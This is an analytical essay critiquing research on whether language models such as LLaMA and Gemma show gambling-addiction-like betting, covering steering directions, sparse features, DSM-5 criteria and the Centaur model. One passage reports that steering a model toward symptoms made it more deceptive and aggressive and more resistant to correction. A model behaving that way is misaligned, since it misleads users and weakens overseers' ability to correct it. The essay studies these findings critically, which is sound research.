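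Since 44% of all active features separated the two groups, the prompts probably differed in many ways. A player who is about to go broke often has little money left and many losses in the log. After three losses in a row, the prompt also included a warning about them. LLaMA was also about to write "Bet" in one group and "Quit" in the other. A feature that responded to any of these differences would have separated the groups, even if it had nothing to do with an appetite for risk.

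The researchers therefore patched the features, replacing a feature's strength with its average from either the bankrupt games or the voluntary stops, to see whether LLaMA's decisions changed. They ran 30 trials per condition. They labeled 441 features, 361 as "safe" and 80 as "risky". The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Patched features | Situation | Change in stopping | Change in bankruptcy |
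|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +29.6 | not given |
| Safe | Risky | +28.4 | −14.2 |
| Risky | Safe | −6.4 | not given |
| Risky | Risky | −7.8 | +11.7 |

The safe features increased stopping by 29.6% and reduced bankruptcy by about half that amount. In their summary of these results, Lee and colleagues mistakenly reported 29.6% as the reduction in bankruptcy.

The averages in the table are probably too high. A rate near 50% measured over 30 trials has a standard error of about 9 points, so some features will seem to have large effects by luck. Averaging only the significant effects will overestimate them, unless the average comes from new trials.

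Most of the safe features were in layers 29 to 31, right before the model's output, where a feature can raise the score of a particular word almost directly. A "safe" feature might therefore just make "Quit" more likely. It would then really cause the model to stop, but would explain very little about why LLaMA gambles.

Lee and colleagues concluded that they had found "fundamental decision-making mechanisms" rather than artefacts of one task, although LLaMA had played only one game.

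### The December revision

Lee and colleagues revised their paper in December 2025. A HackerNoon summary by Plain English Papers probably describes this revision. The summary doesn't specify a version, but its feature counts match neither the September version nor the November one.

The paper reports 23 safe features and 89 risky ones. Patching the safe features raised the stopping rate by 17.8 points in safe situations and lowered the bankruptcy rate by 5.7 points. The summary still presents the gambling patterns as more than mimicry of training data.

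If these figures come from the December revision, the proportions reversed within three months. In September, safe features outnumbered risky ones by more than four to one, and Lee and colleagues inferred that LLaMA's architecture is cautious by default. In the summary, risky features outnumber safe ones by nearly four to one. The layout also reversed, from safe features concentrated in the latest layers to safe features in layers 4 to 19 and risky ones mostly in later layers.

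Part of the change must come from searching more layers, since the September analysis covered only the last seven. That is a reason to distrust conclusions about the model's basic design based on such counts. The summary compares early caution to the prefrontal cortex and later risk-taking to the brain's reward circuitry, but the September layout would have suggested the opposite comparison.

### Predicting bets from internal states

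For the November version, Lee and colleagues tried to predict the betting in each round instead of relying on how games ended, as they had before. They used LLaMA and Gemma, and kept the slot machine but added the four-option investment task and a "mystery wheel" that the model can choose to spin.

A player's balance and the number of rounds played affect the betting measures on their own, so the researchers first used a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict each measure from those two numbers, and subtracted the predictions. They then selected the 200 sparse features most closely related to what was left and fitted a readout to them. The table gives the readout's R² at layer 22, the share of the remaining variation it explained in games not used to fit it.

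| Game | Betting measure | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Loss chasing | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| Slot machine | Betting aggressiveness | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| Slot machine | Extreme betting | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| Investment task | Betting aggressiveness | 0.203 | 0.268 |
| Investment task | Extreme betting | not reliable | 0.307 |
| Mystery wheel | Loss chasing | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| Mystery wheel | Betting aggressiveness | 0.072 | 0.070 |

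On the slot machine, the features explained between 4% and 17% of the remaining variation. These predictions are weak, but no readout could have been perfect because each choice is partly random.

Another problem with the loss-chasing figures is that a readout could predict part of the score by tracking only the last bet, which the log prints. Even repeating the same bet after a loss raises the score, by an amount that depends on both the last bet and the balance. The random forest removed the influence of the balance but not of the last bet.

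Lee and colleagues did find and avoid a more serious error. If the random forest is fitted to data that includes the test rounds, what remains after subtraction contains information about the right answers. On LLaMA's mystery wheel, this leak gave an R² of 0.78 for predicting whether the model escalated after a loss. The R² was 0.29 when the forest was fitted only to the training rounds, the method used for all the figures in the table.

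To test whether the readout was only detecting which prompt was used, the researchers also fitted it to games with some combinations of prompt modules and tested it on games with other combinations. It still predicted escalation after a loss, with an R² from 0.06 to 0.33 depending on the model and game. When they shuffled the answers among rounds with similar balances, the readout did worse than always predicting the average. Layers 25 and 30 gave much the same results as layer 22, so the findings did not depend on choosing that layer. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the predictions were noise or only reflected the balance.

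The predictions were better when the prompt included a goal. In Gemma's slot-machine rounds with middling balances, R² for betting aggressiveness was 0.191 with a goal and 0.044 without one. For LLaMA, it was 0.160 with a goal and 0.113 without. The researchers describe this as autonomy modulating the strength of the readout. But without a goal, Gemma staked only about 5% of its balance on average, and when nearly all bets are small, there is little variation to predict. The states might therefore contain as much information without a goal as with one.

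### What the states add to the game log

A model's internal state would be useful for monitoring only if it revealed information missing from the game log. Lee and colleagues compared the log with sparse features of the model's internal state on 12,246 slot-machine decisions by Gemma. The log alone gave an R² of 0.140, the features alone 0.167, and both together 0.205.

The gain shrank when the researchers expanded the log to 65 variables. They tested the readouts in two ways, keeping together either all rounds of a game or all rounds with the same game state. The sparse features added 0.044 in the first test but only 0.002 in the second, far below the margin of 0.017 that the researchers had set in advance. The full raw internal state, without the autoencoder, added 0.059 in both tests. So the internal state contains information that the log lacks, but the sparse features capture it unreliably.

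Before a model starts its reply, its state depends only on the prompt and on weights that never change during the game, so two rounds can have different states only if their prompts differ. The extra information is therefore not a private urge that arises separately from the prompt. The state improves on the log because it reflects parts of the prompt that the log variables leave out, or because it combines the same facts in ways that help to predict the bet. Lee and colleagues make only the practical claim that the state reveals risk better than the log does, and they call the readout evidence correlational.

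### Three games and their separate rules

In LLaMA and Gemma, the sparse features that best predicted loss chasing on the slot machine did worse than a random baseline on the mystery wheel, and the features from the wheel failed on the slot machine. If the models had a general mechanism for reckless gambling, a readout from one game should work in the others.

Gemma also reused more features across games than LLaMA did. The researchers compared the 200 features that best predicted betting aggressiveness in each game. Any two games shared between 56% and 68% of these features in Gemma, but only 5.5% to 14% in LLaMA. Both ranges are far above the overlap expected by chance, which is under 1%. The September claim about fundamental mechanisms was based on LLaMA, the model whose features depended more on the game.

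The raw states seemed more promising. Lee and colleagues fitted readouts on these states to distinguish games that ended in bankruptcy from games that ended in quitting. They scored each readout by the chance that it would give a bankrupt game a higher reading than a game that ended in quitting, so guessing would score 0.5. A readout fitted on Gemma's slot-machine games scored 0.92 on the mystery wheel. For LLaMA, a readout fitted on the investment task scored about 0.46 on the slot machine, slightly worse than guessing.

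Low balances could explain much of this transfer, because bankrupt players run out of money in every game. To test this, the researchers built a direction from two games and applied it to the third. After they removed everything related to the balance from the states, Gemma's shared direction scored 0.54 to 0.55, while random directions scored 0.60 to 0.66. LLaMA's shared direction still scored higher than the random directions in all three games, but only by 0.655 to 0.649 in the investment task.

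This result also weakens the September analysis, which compared bankruptcies with voluntary stops and had no such control. Lee and colleagues now call that comparison "a coarse probe of risk", because a player may stop after cautious play or after a profitable run. They switched to individual rounds for the steering experiment.

### Building a direction from the bets

The researchers built the steering direction from rounds in which the model could choose its bet and had no goal in the prompt. They again used a random forest to remove the part of the bet-to-balance ratio that the balance and round number predicted. They then selected the quarter of rounds with the highest remaining values and the quarter with the lowest. They averaged the model's internal states in each group and subtracted the low-bet average from the high-bet one. They scaled the difference to a length of 1 and called it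 the behaviour-built direction. They did not use any of the 500 test games to build it.

The researchers added the direction at six neighbouring layers, 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in LLaMA, throughout the prompt and the reply. They chose these layers because they worked better than the other sets of neighbouring layers they tried, but they measured LLaMA's effect again on new runs, so the selection should not have inflated it. One unit of dose was 3% of the typical length of a state at that layer, and the doses ran from −3 to +3. Each dose had 200 trials, with the same game situations and random seeds, so the trials were directly comparable across doses.

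On Gemma, each unit of dose raised the average bet by 4.6% of the balance. Lee and colleagues compared this slope with the slopes for 20 random directions of the same size and found it was 4.42 standard deviations above their average (its z score). These figures imply that a typical random direction raised or lowered the average bet by only about 1% of the balance per unit of dose.

They also tested removing the direction, and ran both tests on two other directions, one from the sparse-feature readout and one that tracked the player's remaining balance.

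| Model | Direction | z score when added | Change in bet-to-balance ratio when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Behaviour-built | 4.42 | −0.037 |
| Gemma | Sparse-feature readout | 0.76 | −0.003 |
| Gemma | Balance | 0.65 | +0.046 |
| LLaMA | Behaviour-built | 3.97 (strongest dose only) | −0.052 |
| LLaMA | Sparse-feature readout | | −0.019 |
| LLaMA | Balance | | −0.006 |

Removing the behaviour-built direction cut Gemma's mean ratio from 0.066 to 0.028. Of the paired trials that changed, 62 went down and 17 went up. LLaMA's ratio fell from 0.211 to 0.159, with 46 trials going down and 24 going up. Only one other removal had an effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero. Removing Gemma's balance direction made Gemma bet more.

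This is the best evidence in any version that something identifiable inside the models affects their bets, though it is clearly stronger for Gemma. The LLaMA comparison used only five random directions, and a direction with no special effect would beat all five one time in six. Strong pushes also damaged the replies. For Gemma, the researchers used a push strength only if at least 80% of the replies contained a readable bet. For LLaMA's slot machine they accepted 50%, so up to half of the replies at a given strength could lack one.

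The removal test did not compare the results with removing random directions. The other two directions provide a partial comparison. Removing them did not lower Gemma's bets, so not every removal makes Gemma cautious. But removing half of the behaviour-built direction cut Gemma's ratio to 0.026, about the same as removing all of it. If the amount of this direction in the state simply controlled the size of the bet, removing half should have had a smaller effect. Perhaps ordinary states always contain some of the direction, so even a partial removal takes them outside their usual range. LLaMA behaved more as expected, with a ratio of 0.185 after half-removal.

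In a separate run, the direction had a stronger effect on Gemma's bets after a loss than after a win. The slopes differed by 0.012, about a quarter of the slope in the main experiment. This is the closest the study comes to finding an internal cause of loss chasing, but the difference may arise only because the effect is measured as a share of the balance, which is smaller after a loss. If the direction added $5 to every bet, the increase would be 6.3% of an $80 balance but only 4.2% of a $120 balance. The researchers could check this by comparing losses and wins that leave the same balance, or by measuring the effect in dollars.

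In Gemma, the effect of the push also depended on the prompt. When the prompt included neither a goal nor an instruction to maximise rewards, each unit of dose raised the average bet by 3.6% of the balance. The figure was 4.7% with a goal added and 2.2% with the instruction added. LLaMA showed the opposite order, but that result disappeared when the researchers left out the unreadable replies and the strongest dose.

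### Why the sparse features could predict bets but not change them

Lee and colleagues tried to change Gemma's bets at layer 22, where their readout worked well, before they settled on six layers. Adding the sparse-feature direction there had no effect across six doses, with a correlation of 0.013 between dose and bet.

The researchers also tried patching, in which they copied layer-22 states from prompts with a goal into prompts without one, to see whether Gemma's average bet would rise from 5.1% of its balance towards the 21.6% it bets with a goal. Depending on how many tokens they copied, Gemma bet 6.8%, 7.9% or 8.1%. They could not distinguish any of these from 5.1%, although all three are a little higher, so a small effect is possible. The copied states evidently did not carry most of the goal's influence. Layer 22 may matter even so, because each new word of Gemma's reply also passes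 through the lower layers, which may still have been processing a prompt with no goal in it.

Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that the sparse-feature readout "reports that risk without moving it", while the direction built from behaviour changes the bets. A reader could easily conclude that the models represent risk in one way and decide how much to bet in another.

An experiment in the appendix points to a simpler explanation for the other direction's failure. The researchers fitted a readout to the same target using the raw states, without the autoencoder. Adding that readout's direction in the same six layers did change Gemma's bets, from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3. They conclude that the other direction fails because of the sparse fit.

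The researchers did not compare the raw readout with random directions, and they had to discard the −3 dose because too many replies were unreadable. The comparison on Gemma is also slightly uneven because the sparse direction was copied from layer 22 and might not suit layers 16 to 21. On LLaMA, however, they refitted the sparse direction at every layer, and removing it still had no reliable effect. Most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial states missed nearly all the true directions, and something similar may have happened here. If so, the gap between predicting and changing bets would come from the autoencoder and would not show how Gemma makes decisions.

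### Pushing one game with a direction from another

A direction that affects bets on one slot machine might represent a general appetite for risk. To test this on Gemma, Lee and colleagues built one direction from bet sizes on the slot machine, one from risky choices in the investment task and one from spins of the mystery wheel. They combined these three into a fourth, shared direction, then added each of the four in all three games.

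Before the runs, the researchers predicted whether each of the twelve combinations would raise or lower risk-taking. They marked two combinations as doubtful because the directions were almost at right angles. They required at least eight of the other ten predictions to be correct, but only seven were. The table gives the z scores, with the doubtful combinations in brackets.

| Direction | Slot machine: size of bets | Investment task: risky choices | Mystery wheel: spins |
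|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine bets | +6.0 | −2.2 | (+3.4) |
| Risky investment choices | −2.9 | +3.3 | +0.26 |
| Mystery-wheel spins | (+4.2) | +3.0 | +0.32 |
| Shared | −3.7 | +3.5 | −0.34 |

All three failures were on the mystery wheel. The researchers say this is because Gemma already spun the wheel 82% of the time, which left little room for an increase. But the direction from the slot-machine game did raise the rate (z = 3.4), so an increase was possible, and it is odd that the wheel's own direction did not produce one. None of these z scores is precise, because each game had only three random directions for comparison.

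The successful predictions are harder to reconcile with a general appetite for risk, because no single direction made Gemma more reckless in every task. The direction that made Gemma bet more on the slot machine made it choose risky investments less often. The shared direction did the opposite, leading to smaller bets on the slot machine and riskier investments. Lee and colleagues predicted these reversals correctly from the angles between the directions, which supports their account of the geometry.

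The games seem to have stake size in common. The researchers built a direction from bet sizes in each of the three games, and these directions were fairly similar, with cosines from 0.43 to 0.67 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Within the investment task, however, the directions for large bets and for risky choices pointed away from each other, with a cosine of −0.67. Gemma apparently represents how much to stake differently from how risky an option to choose.

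The results for LLaMA were worse. Its slot-machine direction raised slot-machine betting by 0.113 across the range of doses, but the directions built from the investment task and the mystery wheel had the opposite of the intended effect in their own games.

### What the direction might represent

The direction built from behaviour contains everything that tended to differ between high-bet and low-bet rounds, apart from the balance and the round number. That could include several ordinary differences.

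The direction may reflect the model's own betting record. A player who has just staked $40 may well stake $40 again, so the logs in high-bet rounds probably show larger earlier bets. Adding the direction might make Gemma process the prompt as if the log were full of large bets and continue that pattern, which would be copying from the prompt rather than trying to win money back. The direction may also reflect the instruction to maximise rewards, which appeared in some of the rounds used to build it and may have been more common among the high bets.

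The direction could also represent large numbers in general. However, the slot-machine direction made Gemma spin the mystery wheel more often. If spinning requires no number, that counts against large numbers being the full explanation. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding the direction while asking Gemma something unrelated to gambling, such as how many chairs a meeting room needs. If the answer also grew, the direction would have little to do with risk.

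The random comparisons don't rule out these possibilities. A random direction doesn't correspond to large earlier bets or to large numbers, so outperforming one shows only that the direction built from behaviour has some specific effect on stakes. Isolating the decision would require matching the high-bet and low-bet rounds on earlier bets and prompt modules as well as balance.

A direction that passed every such test would still be consistent with all the explanations of where the bias came from, because each involves some internal cause. Lee and colleagues built the direction from the finished model's bets and did not change the model's training, so their experiment can locate something that influences the stake but cannot show where it came from.

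### The withdrawn claim

In the November version, Lee and colleagues drop their September claims that the models' decision mechanisms go beyond mimicry and amount to addiction "at the neural level". They keep the title's question of whether language models can develop gambling addiction, but the abstract now defines "addiction-like" as "a behavioural descriptor based on clinical gambling indicators". They claim that a direction built from a model's bets changes how much it wagers, more clearly in Gemma than in LLaMA.

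The early claim about the 441 features has lost its support, but the new results do not directly refute it because the experiments differed. In September the researchers patched features in LLaMA's last layers and counted how often it stopped gambling. In November they combined 200 features into one direction, added or removed it mainly in the middle layers, and measured the size of the bets. LLaMA also went bankrupt far more often in the later games. Finding out how many of the 441 features still have an effect would require repeating the original patching on new trials with matched balances.

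Public comment on the internal experiments has mostly followed the early version of the paper. Birches Health's *A.I. Bots Show Signs of Gambling Addiction, Lack of User Protection* describes "risky" and "safe" circuits and presents them as a sign that the compulsive behaviour reflected how the systems process decisions. Like the earlier press reports, it attributes the circuits to the chatbots as a group, although even the November version examines the internals of only LLaMA and Gemma.

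## How far the behaviour resembles human compulsion

Even if an internal mechanism causes a model's risky bets, it may have little in common with what keeps people playing slot machines. Compulsion means repeating an act despite harm, with an impaired ability to stop. A log of bets can show the repetition, but it is much harder to tell whether the model's ability to stop is impaired.

### The nine signs of gambling disorder

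Clinicians diagnose gambling disorder with the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A diagnosis requires persistent gambling that causes significant impairment or distress, with at least four of nine signs in a 12-month period. According to *Gambling disorder in adolescents*, the disorder is mild with four or five signs, moderate with six or seven, and severe with eight or nine.

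Some of the signs are behaviours that a casino could observe. Others require a life that continues between visits.

| Sign in a person | Evidence from the slot-machine study |
|---|---|
| Needs to stake more for the same excitement (tolerance) | Stakes rose as a share of the balance within games. Excitement was not measured, and nothing carries over to the next game. |
| Is restless or irritable when cutting down (withdrawal) | Cannot apply, because the game ends when the model stops. |
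| Has repeatedly failed to control, cut back or stop gambling | Partly measured, through raised targets and play against advice to stop. |
| Is often preoccupied with gambling | Cannot apply, because the model computes nothing between prompts. |
| Often gambles when distressed | Not measured. |
| Often returns another day to win back losses (chasing) | Measured from round to round, but there is no other day. |
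| Lies to hide the gambling | Not measured. The model has nobody to hide it from. |
| Has put a relationship, job or education at risk | Cannot apply. |
| Relies on others for money | Not measured. The game offers no loans. |

Chasing has the most direct evidence. Lee and colleagues report that when the six models could choose their bets, the bet-to-balance ratio rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. But the ratio also rises by 58% if a player bets about 37% of the balance, loses and repeats the same bet. Repeating a bet after a win lowers the ratio, so the 28% must include bets that grew. Random changes in bet size could produce some of that increase, because the researchers counted every decrease in the ratio as zero. The clearest increases in bet size therefore came after wins, when there was no new loss to chase.

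The evidence for tolerance has a similar weakness. In LLaMA's games with free bets, the ratio tended to rise with the round number, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.11 in games with fixed bets. But a shrinking balance can raise the ratio without any need for more excitement.

Failed attempts to stop are hard to observe in this game because a model that chooses to stop cannot resume playing. The nearest equivalent is raising a target, but a model that does this has changed its plan, whereas a person with the disorder often fails to carry out a plan.

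A generous count therefore gives three signs, one fewer than a diagnosis requires. A looser measure of preoccupation could add a fourth. *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, which covers what operators can detect from customers' accounts, measures preoccupation by the time and money a customer spends. Claude-3.5-Haiku played about 28 rounds per game with free bets and 5 with fixed bets, so it might look preoccupied by this measure. But the measure makes sense for people because gambling takes time from their other activities, and a model playing the game has no other activities to give up.

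Lee and colleagues write that "addiction-like" is "not a claim that an LLM experiences craving or withdrawal", and they make no claim about subjective experience or suffering. They say the models' decisions match the diagnostic criteria in three ways: the models lose control over bet size, chase losses and raise their own goals. Of these, only loss chasing closely matches one of the nine criteria.

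The omitted sign, withdrawal, may be the most important one in gambling disorder. *Network analysis of DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder* examined how the signs occur together in a large sample of patients seeking treatment and found that withdrawal was the most central for both men and women. The researchers suggest that patients may gamble to escape the discomfort of not gambling. Their data don't show which signs cause the others, but gambling to escape discomfort fits the ordinary meaning of compulsion better than raising bets does.

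Goodman's older criteria for behavioural addiction, reprinted in *Impairments of Sociocognitive Functions in Individuals with Behavioral Addictions*, require the person to feel growing tension before the act, pleasure or relief during it, and a lack of control. A clinician can ask a patient about these feelings, but a model's answers are subject to the gaming problem, because the model was trained on many descriptions of what addicts feel and may be imitating them.

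### Three accounts of what goes wrong in people

The diagnostic signs only describe compulsion. Computational accounts try to explain it as a fault in learning or choosing, which gives researchers something more specific to look for in a language model.

**Prediction errors.** Many accounts start with the prediction errors that drive learning from rewards. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a simple learning rule that leaves out later rewards:

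*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here *V* is the learner's estimate of what an option is worth, *r* is the reward, and the learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. In David Redish's 2004 model of drug addiction, the drug produces a positive error that learning can never cancel, so the drug's estimated value keeps growing.

A slot machine contains no drug, but learning more from wins than from losses could also make it seem too valuable. Suppose a player bets $10 a round on the Gwangju machine and has a learning rate of 0.2 after wins and 0.1 after losses. The estimate settles where the average upward and downward changes balance:

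0.3 × 0.2 × (30 − *V*) = 0.7 × 0.1 × *V*

This gives a *V* of about $13.85, although the bet returns only $9 on average. The player would keep betting because the bet seems profitable.

A matching mechanism in a language model would be a signal that tracks prediction errors and overweights wins, and correcting this imbalance should make the model stop playing. Demircan and colleagues found signals resembling prediction errors in Llama, but they did not look for such an imbalance in a losing game. A model with fixed weights would also have to rebuild its estimate from the log in every game, while a gambler can build one over years.

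**Habits.** Another account says that compulsive people rely too much on habit, repeating what paid off before, and too little on planning. Psychologists measure the balance with the two-step task. In one version, the player picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. The unusual trips separate habit from planning:

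| Last trip | Choice from habit | Choice from planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Usual planet, no treasure | Other ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | Other ship | Same ship |

Claire Gillan and colleagues reported in 2016 that people with more compulsive symptoms planned less on a type of task in which players choose between two ships to reach planets and find treasure. A player who finds treasure after a ship makes an unusual trip should switch ships, because the other ship is more likely to go to that planet.

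At least one language model, Centaur, has done the task. Binz, Akata and colleagues made Centaur by training Llama on human choices, and they report the results in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Some runs looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as with people. But Centaur's training data included people playing the spaceship version, so it may have learned to reproduce both kinds of player. We can't tell from this result whether an ordinary chat model gambles from habit.

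A more direct test would make further winnings worthless partway through the game. After twenty rounds, researchers could tell the player that it keeps its current balance but the casino will cancel any further winnings. A player that plans would stop at once, while one acting from habit might continue. The slot-machine study did not include this test. LLaMA's gambling despite an instruction to play rationally is similar, but the model might simply have failed to follow the instruction.

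**Beliefs about control.** People may also keep gambling because they think they can influence the result. Researchers can compare this belief with the real effect of an action:

Δ*P* = *P*(win if the player acts) − *P*(win if the player doesn't)

If a gambler wins 30% of spins with a lucky system and 30% without it, the difference between the two rates, Δ*P*, is zero. A gambler who uses the system on every spin never sees how often they would win without it, and may believe it works. In 2013, Cristina Orgaz, Ana Estévez and Helena Matute reported that pathological gamblers were more vulnerable to this illusion of control in a learning task.

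The models sometimes write as if they believed they could influence chance outcomes. In one reply, condensed by Lee and colleagues, Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote that two $5 bets had won and two $10 bets had lost, so smaller bets might help. Phrases suggesting this illusion of control or an inability to stop account for much of the increase in gambling language under the goal prompt. This is evidence about wording, and a model can write such phrases without basing its bets on them.

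To match the human mechanism, the model would need an internal estimate of its chance of winning that rises when it chooses the bet itself. Altering that estimate would also have to change how the model bets. Researchers could start by asking the model for its chance of winning before each spin, then comparing its answers when it chose the amount with its answers when the program did. The published keyword counts do not test for this mechanism.

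### The claim that models contain psychopathological computations

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the gambling study, make the strongest claim for a match between models and mental disorders in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*. They argue that behaviour alone cannot establish such a match, and they list the gambling study among work whose surface similarities to human disorders don't necessarily reveal the underlying computations.

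Their definition comes from network theory, in which a disorder is a set of symptoms that keep one another going. Guilt causes low mood, low mood causes hopelessness, and hopelessness causes more guilt. The person is trapped because the loop continues after the original trigger has gone. Lee, Hwang and colleagues say that a model carries out such a computation if it meets two conditions:

- It has internal features corresponding to symptoms, and these features activate one another in cycles from one reply to the next.
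- Activating the features causes problem behaviour, and activating several together makes the model resist correction.

The researchers looked for 12 features in 12 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. Six represented signs of depression, such as guilt and risk aversion, and six represented signs of mania, such as grandiosity and risk-seeking. To find these features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on sentences labelled by symptom. On Qwen3-32B, the main example, the autoencoder's accuracy at recognising the symptoms ranged from 0.83 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

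In the main experiment, each model answered 30 questions about its mood, self-image and behaviour in each of 50 rounds. For each question, the researchers showed the model its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one, so it could not copy an earlier answer. They steered one symptom for the first 25 rounds and then stopped.

Steering one sign of depression activated the others, and many stayed active after the steering ended. Signs of mania also activated one another, while links between the two groups were weaker. The links were denser in larger models. In separate simulations, steering Qwen toward a negative bias made it less cooperative and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant.

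The researchers then told models with active symptoms to respond normally. This worked less well when several symptoms were active than when only one was, even after they controlled for the strength of activation. Larger models corrected themselves better overall, but combining symptoms increased their resistance more. Most models with fewer than four billion parameters showed the opposite pattern.

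The persistence is less impressive than it sounds. When the steering stops, the next prompt still contains up to 29 gloomy answers, and a model that continues text consistently will write another. An experimenter could test whether anything persists inside the model by replacing those answers with neutral ones just as the steering ends. The gloomy tone should then disappear, because the weights are fixed and each reply starts from the prompt.

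Lee, Hwang and colleagues accept that the models match patterns in their training text, and consider this compatible with their claim. They use the resistance result to answer the objection about consistency. They argue that a prompt about a single symptom is more consistent than one about several, so it should be harder to correct if the objection were right, but in the larger models it was easier.

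That reply doesn't rule out role-play. Guilt, low mood and hopelessness together suggest a depressed character much more strongly than guilt alone, so a model playing that character should be harder to correct. The prompt also encourages role-play by telling the model that it is "capable of subjective experience" and asking it to describe that experience. The researchers call personas too loosely defined to test, but repeating the experiment without that part of the prompt would be a simple first test.

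The steering was also strong. For Qwen and Llama, the researchers tested pushes of 8% to 64% of the state's length in four layers at once, and chose the strengths that most activated a symptom without ruining the text. By comparison, Anthropic's emotion experiments used 5%.

Even if the claim is right, it concerns depression and mania, not compulsion. The researchers studied symptoms that a sentence can express and left out faults in mental processes, such as impaired attention. Compulsion is largely a fault of this kind, in the process of stopping. The researchers also say their results do not imply that models suffer or have mental disorders in a clinical sense.

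A gambling version of the experiment could test for a loop in which a loss activates a need to recover it, the need raises the bet, and the bigger bet leads to a bigger loss. The experimenter would activate the need for a few rounds, stop, and then give the model the log and balance of an ordinary game. If the bets returned to normal, the loop had depended on the game record.

### What Centaur says about inferring mechanisms

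Centaur is a good test of whether matching behaviour implies a matching mechanism, because its makers trained it to match human choices. Marcel Binz, who led the work, told BBC Science Focus that the institute's approach is to build models that "artificially reproduce whatever is going on in the human mind" (*This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*).

Binz and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights to Llama 3.1 70B and trained them on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. The last column converts each score into a typical probability.

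| Model | Score | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in the two-step task, and in a kind of logic test that was not in its training data.

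In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could predict people's choices better than the specialised models even without a description of the task. When they removed the record of earlier choices, Centaur did worse than those models on some tasks. Much of its advantage seems to come from patterns in sequences of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves.

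Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed everything from the prompt except the sequence of key presses, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the tasks. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always output "J", it kept predicting the human choices and beat the specialised models on all four. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

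The test with only key presses supports the shortcut explanation well. The "J" test is weaker evidence, because the prompt still contained a record of someone who plainly wasn't always pressing J. Centaur is meant to predict that person's next choice, so ignoring the instruction to always press J was reasonable. Centaur also predicted best with the original prompt on every task, so it did use information beyond the key presses.

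Namazova and colleagues point out that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person chooses machine A 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses machine B 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the program made the choices itself, starting with machine A, it would never switch.

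In one game, Centaur chose between two machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 rounds. In some runs, Centaur never switched machines. Ordinary Llama predicted the choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly when it played. The comparison player was a simulated learner, not a person. But in a card-sorting test designed for people, Centaur also kept using an outdated rule much more often than human participants did.

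A tendency to predict repeats could explain why the model stays with a machine after the machine stops paying out, even though this looks compulsive. The tendency would come from human data, but it would not be the reason that people with a gambling disorder keep playing.

Binz's group had anticipated part of this objection by letting Centaur play on its own. On a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur failed to reproduce how people's choices change with the number of rounds left. Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different things. Live Science asked Binz's group about Liu and Ding's criticisms for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but received no response before publication.

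Another critic, Jeffrey Bowers, told Science that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven, according to the extract in *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). This is good evidence that Centaur's short-term memory works differently from a person's. Bowers also reported reaction times of one millisecond, but these are weaker evidence because a text model can only write a reaction time as text. He compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work differently inside.

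The *Nature* paper reports that Centaur's internal states predicted human brain activity better after training. In one test, on people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007. Even a large improvement could reflect shared information without a shared mechanism.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, the view that a mental process is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. But functionalists also care what the internal states do. Block's lookup machine, for example, gives sensible answers without the processing that normally produces them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) therefore calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

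Centaur was trained on millions of human choices and compared with people in detail. If its successes don't establish a human-like mechanism, the resemblance between a chat model's bets and a few clinical signs is much weaker evidence of one.

### Other reasons a model might keep playing

Persistent play has at least three simpler explanations, and experimenters can test each by changing the game.

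| Explanation | Change to the game | Result if the explanation is right | Result expected from compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys a prompt that invites play. | Say that the money is someone's savings and that the model may ignore the machine. | It stops. | It keeps betting. |
| It is bad at arithmetic about risk. | Make it work out the average return before each bet. | It stops once it gets the sum right. | It gets the sum right and bets anyway. |
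| It continues the pattern in the log. | Replace the log with one sentence stating the total lost. | It bets less often. | It keeps betting, because the loss remains. |

The prompts encourage play. The basic prompt in the November version begins "You are playing a slot machine game at a casino" and lists betting before stopping. The goal module is an instruction to set a target and make decisions based on it. If the target is above the current balance, a model that stops before reaching it is not following that instruction.

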